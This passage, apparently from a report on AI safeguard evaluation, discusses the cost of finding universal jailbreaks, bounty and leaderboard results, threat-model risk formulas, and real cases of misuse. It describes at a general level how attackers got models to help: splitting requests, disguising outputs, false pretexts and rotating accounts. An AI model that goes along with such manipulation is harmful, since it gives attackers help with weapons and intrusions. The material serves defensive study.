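| Queries | How much probing the provider could notice | A script can send thousands cheaply |
| Dollars | The price of using the model, and sometimes labour | Some attackers already have the tools |
| Skill | Who could find the jailbreak at all | Testers have no agreed scale |
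| Blocked accounts | The obstacle that monitoring creates | Attackers can buy replacements |

If finding a universal jailbreak for Larch took 2,000 queries and the provider closed each account after 40, an attacker would need 50 accounts. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave called account bans weak because resellers make new accounts easy to get, and suggested a minimum deposit. If attackers lost a $100 deposit with each ban, attacking Larch would cost them $5,000 more.

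### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype that used one classifier to check requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another to check its answers. They trained both on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

They defined a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets detailed, specific harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. They chose this target because a non-expert can't check the answers and needs help with many steps.

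The team invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the prototype for rewards of up to $15,000 per report, and about 183 actively participated. Over two months, these testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, based on usage logs and the testers' own accounts of their time.

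A language model graded each answer against details supplied by a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five.

The prototype was too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic. Many of the best reports also exploited the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it looked harmless, while others produced very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let some text through after the classifier raised an alarm. The team didn't count it against the classifiers, although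 a real attacker could have used the error too.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Since 339 people also passed the first question, the count probably leaves out those who didn't pass it.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was borderline universal because it needed parts of the answer as input. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two combined several jailbreaks.

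Two test conditions made the attack easier. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have investigated suspicious users and blocked new techniques.

### What later versions changed

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the early classifiers. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which couldn't see the request, missed the meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three newer systems:

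- The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request.
- The two-stage system adds a cheaper classifier that checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one.
- The production system replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity.

Anthropic says the production system needs about 1 percent more computing power, compared with 23.7 percent more for an early version. The production system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic during a month-long trial.

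The next table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
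| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The top row describes a more practical version of the prototype, which refused less than 0.1 percent of traffic. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of its four universal jailbreaks. Much of the prototype's resistance to jailbreaks may therefore have come from its high refusal rate.

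The rates fall steadily, but they are based on few discoveries. At the top row's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of producing at most one. At the two-stage system's rate, that chance would be about half. The bounty results are therefore moderate evidence that the production system is stronger than the oldest version, but almost no evidence that it is stronger than the two-stage system. The questions and payments also changed between tests.

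### How long AISI's experts needed

AISI times how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier model took 10 minutes, because it still had a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new technique, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Each model was evaluated only once, so some of the fortyfold difference could come from luck or from which expert did the test.

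The time needed to find a jailbreak varies just as much between subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gave times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. In data from a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

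AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the version AISI attacked, and the released product may have been harder to break.

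Expert hours are also becoming a less complete measure of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that Zhu and colleagues later tested, to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who leaves such a search running may work only briefly while it makes a great many queries, so a report should give both the expert hours and the number of queries.

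### How FAR.AI calculates a price

FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses effort in dollars. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks and 500 combinations that an experienced tester had chosen. They saved money by testing in stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of the five domains.
2. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24 more from that domain.
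3. If it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72 of the domain's requests and applied the 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks, random search | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of each, random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 if any exist | Over $14,000 if any exist |

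The averages are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 would have cost about $3,650 in total. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives Grok's average as $24.

But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and can't buy a sixty-third of a search. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost to try combinations in random order and stop at the first success:

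cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

The attacker screens each combination on eight requests. If it works on at least half, the attacker continues to 103 requests, enough to be reasonably sure that it is universal. The redundancy factor accounts for near-duplicates, which raise the expected cost because ten versions of one idea give the attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

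If one combination in ten survives screening, the average combination takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. If each attempt on Larch costs 2 cents, one combination in 50 proves universal, and the redundancy factor is 2, the expected cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35.

With this method, the cost ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the four domains in which Grok's safeguards failed, cyberattacks had the lowest average cost but the highest cost with this method. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay much more, $719 to $954 for Grok.

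Both ranges leave out biology, where neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak. The $58 headline price is therefore misleading for anyone concerned only with biological weapons.

Errors in judging probably hid some jailbreaks. The automated judges missed 23.6 percent of the answers that humans labeled successful and wrongly passed 2.3 percent of those labeled failures. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 75 percent of requests would have scored about 58 percent and missed the threshold. A combination would have had to work on nearly all requests to score 75 percent.

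### What a failed search rules out

Testers can use the earlier formula for repeated attempts to work out what a failed search rules out. If *n* independent attempts have all failed, the highest chance of success per attempt, *p*, that still leaves a 5 percent chance of such a run is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 1,000 random combinations produce no universal jailbreak, the 95 percent upper bound on the share that work is about 0.3 percent, by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of trials). FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate about 300,000 could still work.

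The same reasoning applies to hours of effort. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours, which is compatible with an average of about one every 1,600 hours. Participants in the later public demonstration, which used different questions, found one in about 3,700 hours, which shouldn't have been surprising.

For the production system, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a rate of one every 580 hours. Ten people working full-time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half. Even the oldest system in the table, at its rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, would have about a one-in-three chance of going 198,000 queries without one.

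The $14,000 floor for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also comes from the rule of three. It is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, so some attackers would spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,500. Timm and colleagues instead describe the floor as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95 percent confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. Their report gives the same floor wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't be used to rank those results.

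All these bounds assume that future attempts resemble past ones. A thousand failures with fixed prompts do not bound the success rate of an attacker who changes the prompt after each refusal. Small variations of one idea also do not count as independent attempts.

### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

Testing of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the type of search matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (roughly 80 years on a single GPU) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. According to the security vendor Penligent, the card also reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These attacks worked on long tasks and did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability.

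OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI ran its tests the following week and found nothing. On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten Sol to help with cyberattacks. They may have meant one that AISI found or a newer one.

In either case, the discovery doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI used only fixed prompts and OpenAI had already blocked the attacks that AISI reported. But it does show that the $14,000 floor is not the price of breaking Sol by the cheapest available method. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which AISI had broken in six hours, though possibly in an earlier configuration. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200.

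### Testers and real attackers

Testers often have advantages that real attackers lack. Anthropic described the design of its safeguards to the bounty's participants and told them which answers had passed. However, real attackers may have more time, and they don't have to pass the screening for ethical judgment that Anthropic applied to its applicants. The choice of testers can also change the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The zero for that system in the table covers only what the bounty's participants found.

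Gleave estimates that jailbreaking the strongest commercial models takes a determined expert weeks of work, much longer than AISI's published times. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model.

Pay also affects what testers look for. The first bounty paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for an experienced security specialist. An answer earned its reward once it had half the detail of the unguarded model's answer, so participants had no financial reason to improve it further. Confidentiality terms also deterred some skilled people. In the public demonstration, Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, and all the full successes came on the sixth and seventh. The prizes may have contributed to those successes, as may the extra days of practice.

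Willison objected to the bounty's focus on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He has a point, since an attacker who already knows most of what they need may need only one answer. A universal jailbreak matters more to a novice who needs help at every stage. A test can cover both kinds of attacker if it also records how long it takes to get the first useful answer to each question.

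FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, and exclude the labour of building it. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without such tools, the figures can be used to compare models but aren't actual prices. That labour may be modest for a basic attack, since some building blocks take about fifteen minutes to find online. Skill can also lower the cost. About 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, compared with 6 percent of the random ones.

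All these measures describe the first person to find a jailbreak. Anyone who later copies it from a forum or buys it avoids most of the work until the developer blocks it. If an expert spends seven hours finding a technique and 100 people use it, the search time averages about four minutes per user.

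## Threat models that link a test result to harm

Seven hours of expert searching would put off someone who is merely curious, but not a criminal group that expects to earn a million dollars. A search time or success rate is therefore a poor guide to harm without a threat model, which specifies who is attacking and what they want. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats threat modelling as a branch of risk modelling, which traces the path from a source of danger to harm. Threat modelling usually assumes an adversary who intends the harm.

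### Describing the attacker

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. Zhang proposes that testers specify an attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon before they start, as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. A jailbreak report should also state the target and the access level. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends recording whether the attacker can change the model's parameters, system instructions or generation settings.

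For Larch, a threat model for cyberattacks on companies might describe two groups.

| | Novices with a chat account | Experts with API access |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals working alone | Small criminal groups |
| Skill | Can follow instructions but can't tell when they are wrong | Can test and correct faulty code |
| Budget | $500 | $50,000 |
| Patience | A few weeks | Six months |
| Target | Small businesses with weak security | Mid-sized companies |
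| Where Larch could help | Nearly every step | The one or two slowest steps |

The last row matters because an attack is a sequence of steps, and a model adds risk only where it saves effort or makes success more likely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides nine kinds of cyberattack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Its estimates suggest AI helps most with three of the fourteen tactics: getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage. But the estimates varied a lot within each tactic.

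A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes another team's method for finding bottlenecks in an attack. That team counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the resources for the whole attack, then measured how much AI reduced those resources. A jailbreak that unblocks help only with easy steps adds little risk, even if it works reliably.

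### The UK institute's five steps

In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published guidance on testing safeguards against misuse. The summary in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers.

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep both working over time.
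3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, from expert attacks, fixed test sets or automated attacks. Outside organisations should either collect some of the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and share the reasoning for review.

Step 1 determines what counts as a failure. If Larch's makers require that "users cannot get help with cyberattacks", even a narrow jailbreak violates the requirement. They could instead require that nobody with one chat account, $500 and three weeks can get working help with every step of an intrusion. Testers can check this requirement, and a jailbreak that takes an expert two months would not violate it.

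The five steps don't include a way to convert hours of testing into an amount of risk, so a developer who follows them still has to decide how many hours are enough.

### From testers' hours to deterred attackers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to convert a test result into an estimate of harm. The paper, written with researchers from the UK institute, follows the institute's five steps for a hypothetical developer. It assumes attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

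Threat-model experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. Skilled testers then try to get useful answers, and the developer plots how many requests each tester gets answered against the time spent getting past safeguards. Instead of banning testers, which would interrupt the work, the developer tells them when a ban would have happened and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

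The developer combines this with two estimates from experts: how likely a novice is to succeed after a given time, and how long novices are willing to keep trying. Expected harm per year is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how the time that novices will invest is distributed. The developer calculates *R* without the assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with the safeguarded one. Only *p*(*t*) changes. If fulfilling *r* requests takes *r*/*Q* days on the unguarded assistant and getting past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

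*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

In words, the novice makes the same progress but makes it later.

Suppose 50 novices a year attempt an attack that needs 100 answers from Larch. At two answers a day, each would need 50 days if Larch had no safeguards. Testing suggests that safeguards add 70 days: 43 to find ways past them and 27 to replace nine banned accounts at three days each. Without Larch, the same progress would take 200 days. For simplicity, anyone who gets that far has a 5 percent chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none.

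| | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Larch | 200 | 4% | 0.10 |
| Larch without safeguards | 50 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Larch with safeguards | 120 | 10% | 0.25 |

The safeguards deter 15 of the 20 novices who would have finished with an unguarded Larch, and they delay the other five by ten weeks. Larch's contribution falls from 0.90 to 0.15 expected successes a year.

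A universal jailbreak undermines this protection because the novice has to search only once. If it took seven hours to find and never triggered a ban, the 120 days would shrink to just over 50, and nearly all the deterred novices would return. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore pays for reported jailbreaks, buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for novices, and updates its models every 24 hours to block known ones.

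The developer also promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues used example figures to simulate all the safeguards failing at once, and the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit. A month was short enough in this simulation because novices needed a long time to cause harm. The researchers acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harm that takes only a few days, and leave that problem open.

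The calculation is one part of a safety case, and other parts rest on judgement. The testers must be more capable than the novices, be well paid for success, and own no shares in the company, since these might tempt them to go easy on it. Experts must also agree that the assistant could raise risk above the limit only by helping novices along one specified path. If expert users of an API are a bigger danger, a sound calculation about novices will leave out most of the risk.

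The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring how to turn safeguard test results into estimates of the remaining risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* names catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could produce them. If a model would substantially contribute to one of those scenarios, the framework ties its deployment to safeguards. A company can have a threat model like this without calculating any probabilities.

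### Comparing two jailbreaks

A simpler formula covers several groups of attackers at once:

added harm = sum over groups of *N* × (*p*_with − *p*_without) × *H*

For each group, *N* is the number of attacks it attempts per year, *p*_with is the share that succeed when it can use the safeguarded model, *p*_without is the share that succeed with other tools, and *H* is the harm from each success. A jailbreak increases harm to the extent that it raises *p*_with. The baseline, *p*_without, should include free models as well as search engines, for the same reasons as in uplift trials.

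Suppose testers report two jailbreaks of Larch. The chat jailbreak works on 60 percent of prompts but yields only simple malicious code, which experts can already write. The API jailbreak works on 5 percent of prompts and yields advanced help, but it requires scripts and skills that novices lack.

| | Chat jailbreak, used by novices | API jailbreak, used by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per prompt | 60% | 5% |
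| Attacks attempted per year | 2,000 | 50 |
| Attacks that succeed without Larch | 1% | 20% |
| Attacks that succeed with Larch | 2% | 30% |
| Loss per successful attack | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Added loss per year | $1 million | $5 million |

The API jailbreak succeeds one-twelfth as often as the chat jailbreak but adds five times as much expected loss. Its low success rate is only a minor obstacle to an expert, who can write a script to send the prompt repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, 60 of them have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one answer. The chat jailbreak doubles the novices' chance of success, but most of them still fail at later steps.

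Fixing *N* leaves out people who may attempt an attack only because the jailbreak exists. Murray, Quarks and colleagues therefore estimate four factors separately, with and without AI: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches, the chance of success and the damage. No single factor dominated across their nine scenarios. If the chat jailbreak tripled the number of novice attacks to 6,000, expected losses from novices would rise from $1 million to $6 million, the same $5 million increase as for the API jailbreak.

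### How access changes the result

Suppose Larch's provider monitors API accounts closely. The experts need 40 jailbroken answers to finish their project, and each answer has a 5 percent chance of triggering an alert that ends the project. They would finish only 13 percent of the time (0.95^40). If an unfinished project gives them no advantage, monitoring cuts the API jailbreak's added loss from $5 million to about $640,000, less than the chat jailbreak's, without changing the success rate per prompt. Monitoring would be much less effective against an attacker who needed only one answer, because 95 percent of those attempts would not trigger an alert.

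This estimate depends on the alert stopping the experts. If they can buy another account and resume, monitoring mostly delays them, and the developer has to measure the delay, as in Clymer and colleagues' ban test. Attackers use illegal API resellers, according to the National Cyber Security Centre, whose findings Martin (2026) covers in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations and has widened the context it monitors for high-risk users. The first change should help the safeguards catch a project spread over forty conversations.

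Vetting customers changes *N* by keeping some attackers out. But developers often give vetted customers weaker safeguards, so a stolen or dishonestly obtained vetted account can be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary account. A threat model for vetted access needs a separate row for these stolen or dishonestly obtained accounts.

Attackers can remove the safeguards from a model with open weights, so the safeguards matter little in the calculation. The value of *p*_with is then the success rate with an unguarded model, regardless of the results of prompt tests before release.

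Capability tests are more informative here. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, which affects the baseline.

A new open-weight model can also change how much harm a jailbreak of a closed model adds. Suppose a rival releases free weights that let 28 percent of the experts' attacks succeed. The API jailbreak of Larch then adds two percentage points to their success rate instead of ten, or $1 million a year instead of $5 million. Repairing Larch would now prevent less harm, but the companies under attack are no safer, because experts who use Larch still succeed 30 percent of the time. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group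 Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If so, strong safeguards on a closed model mainly give defenders more time to prepare.

### What a complete jailbreak could unlock

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows roughly the most that a jailbreak could give an attacker on the same task. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a test, in which three OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find, unlike an easier network the institute had built. Constantin (2026) gives the hours and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

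| Model, safeguards off | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its success rate under these conditions is about 78 percent. An attacker with a complete jailbreak, meaning one that bypassed every safeguard without weakening the model, could expect similar results on a similar network. Results would be worse with a jailbreak that greatly reduced the model's capability (a heavy "jailbreak tax").

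The comparison with Sol shows that jailbreaks can become more dangerous even as they succeed less often, because each success could do much more harm. Astra resisted OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests much better than Sol did. But a complete jailbreak of Astra would have let an attacker take over Zero Energy by leaving the model to work alone, while a complete jailbreak of Sol probably would not have.

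The change also affects which safety arguments a developer can make. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes an inability argument (the system couldn't do the harm even without safeguards) from a control argument (the system can't do it with the safeguards in place). Based on this test, OpenAI could make an inability argument for Sol on networks like Zero Energy, but not for either Astra model, so it has to show that the Astra models' safeguards work. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating it applies to models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

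Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both made success easier than it would be against a defended company with the same controls. However, real-world harm could still exceed what the test showed, because many real companies have weaker controls than Zero Energy, and a skilled person directing the model might achieve more than the model did alone.

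The result also covers only part of the formula. It helps estimate *p*_with for an attacker who has defeated every safeguard, but not how many attackers can do that, how many would try or how much damage they would cause. It does suggest that the cost of running the model would hardly deter anyone. If a complete attack uses $168 of computing, most of the remaining obstacles are getting access, defeating the safeguards and finding a target.

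### Guesses and false precision

Nobody knows how many novices will attack small businesses with Larch next year, and multiplying four guesses gives a result that looks more precise than any of them. Safety cases have a related problem because they depend on many claims all being true. If a case rests on ten independent claims and each is 95 percent certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent.

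The people who build these models largely accept the criticism. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious values, but warn that too much caution could cause repeated false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. For one of their scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success.

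The main argument for putting estimated numbers in a threat model is that any risk rating already depends on guesses. A developer who calls a jailbreak "low risk" has assumed something about attackers and damage, but readers can't see what. Writing these assumptions as numbers shows where two experts disagree. It also makes forecasts easier to prove wrong, because a prediction that losses will rise tenfold is easier to check than a prediction that they will rise "significantly".

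The analyst then runs a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time across its plausible range to see which guesses affect the conclusion. For Larch, the conclusion is that the API jailbreak adds more expected loss than the chat jailbreak and so should be fixed first.

| Input | First estimate | Plausible range | Added loss from that group | Does the order reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice attacks per year | 2,000 | 500 to 8,000 | $0.25 million to $4 million | No |
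| Novices' gain from Larch | 1 point | 0.2 to 3 points | $0.2 million to $3 million | No |
| Experts' gain from Larch | 10 points | 1 to 15 points | $0.5 million to $7.5 million | Yes, below 2 points |
| Loss per expert success | $1 million | $0.4 million to $3 million | $2 million to $15 million | No |

Larch's makers should therefore spend their research money on measuring how much the model helps experts. A better count of novices would not change the ranking by itself, but it could if another estimate were also wrong. For example, if there were 8,000 novice attacks and the gain were three points, the chat jailbreak would add $12 million and rank first.

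Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation to combine estimates. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each input, and a computer draws values from all the ranges thousands of times. An analyst can use the resulting spread of losses to estimate the probability that annual damage will exceed a given sum. This shows uncertainty that a single total would omit, but only the uncertainty that the experts include in their ranges. In the cyber study, language models standing in for experts gave narrower ranges than people did, and there is no evidence that the models were more accurate.

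The objection matters more for some uses of the formula than for others. Deciding which of two jailbreaks to repair first takes only a rough comparison, and errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out. But a developer whose safety case commits to keeping risk below a fixed threshold needs absolute numbers that are about right. For that purpose, the evidence may support nothing more precise than bands that each span a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues add that there is still little data on harm traceable to AI, which makes it hard to check any of these models against what attackers have done.

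## Records of real misuse

Most public evidence about attackers who use AI models comes from the companies that caught them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish case studies of users they have removed from their services. There is much less evidence about attackers whom no company caught. The main exception is a set of interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria.

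### Three attackers caught by AI companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian developer who built tools to spy on other Iranians. The developer used free accounts on Claude's website, spread over 16 organisations with one member each. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. With Claude's help, the developer produced fake login pages, keystroke recorders, and tools to copy people's mailboxes.

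Claude would have had a 90 percent refusal rate on a benchmark of plain requests in this case, yet the project went ahead. Anthropic saw the developer build and test the tools but not use them, so the record doesn't show how many people the tools harmed. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the accounts.

In the second case, a group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of human software engineers, and ran several copies at once with different roles. They hid what the software was for and divided the work between sessions. The safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all, and Claude helped write guidance software. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

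Anthropic found this group through its own investigations into suspected weapons work, and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so closing its accounts couldn't stop it from using that software.

In the third case, the attacker needed only to lie about their purpose. In 2025 Google reported that someone who had broken into a computer system asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in that system. Gemini refused, but it helped after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. The attacker reused this story for several weeks, including for phishing. Google observed this on its own service and describes the help as information that could be misused, which does not show that the help caused damage.

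### Boko Haram's trained users

*God has helped us, and so will AI* (2026), by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, draws on 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign trainers linked to Islamic State brought laptops to the camps of one of the group's two factions and taught selected commanders how to write prompts and get past refusals. Members of the rival faction said they had received training through other contacts.

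Both factions set up specialist units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed their questions to these units. When a model refused a request, trained users worked around the restriction or asked the trainers for help. If an account was blocked, they moved to another. Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, citing The New York Times, reports that they disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects.

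Some questions probably needed no disguise. ADF Magazine reports that commanders asked how to get motorcycles across the trenches around military bases, which could easily seem innocent. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, sent 27 models almost 2,500 single prompts based on real terrorist use. The models fully refused 57 percent, and about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. A group that asks several models may therefore often get something useful on the first attempt.

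The former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. One said that the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that it enabled attacks the group couldn't otherwise have carried out. It is also hard to tell from the interviews how much the chatbots contributed and how much the trainers did, since Islamic State's networks were passing on weapons skills and tactics long before they taught anyone to use AI.

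These interviews are still the best evidence of what attackers do with the answers, because the interviewees described events that no AI company could see. It is less clear how much they show about current safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mainly to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Juelich didn't test whether the same methods work on the latest models.

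### How real attackers differ from the assumed ones

No named prompt, such as DAN, appears in these accounts. This is only weak evidence that attackers don't use such prompts, because companies have good reason not to publish wording that worked. The behaviour described in the accounts resembles some tests much more closely than others.

| What attackers did | Example | Where tests cover it |
|---|---|---|
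| Asked plainly | Dating apps that ran Claude behind fake profiles | Baseline measurements without a jailbreak |
| Claimed a false purpose | The Gemini user's hacking competition | Many collections of techniques |
| Split the work up | The Iranian developer and the Yemeni group | Some tests with several messages, but rarely across sessions |
| Reworded after a refusal | A Chinese police academy student who got Claude to name ten people for the police to "control" | Tests in which attackers can adapt |
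| Moved to another model | A platform for biology researchers | Rarely, since most tests attack one model at a time |
| Tried thousands of techniques | An AI company that wanted Claude's reasoning | Automated searches such as FAR.AI's |

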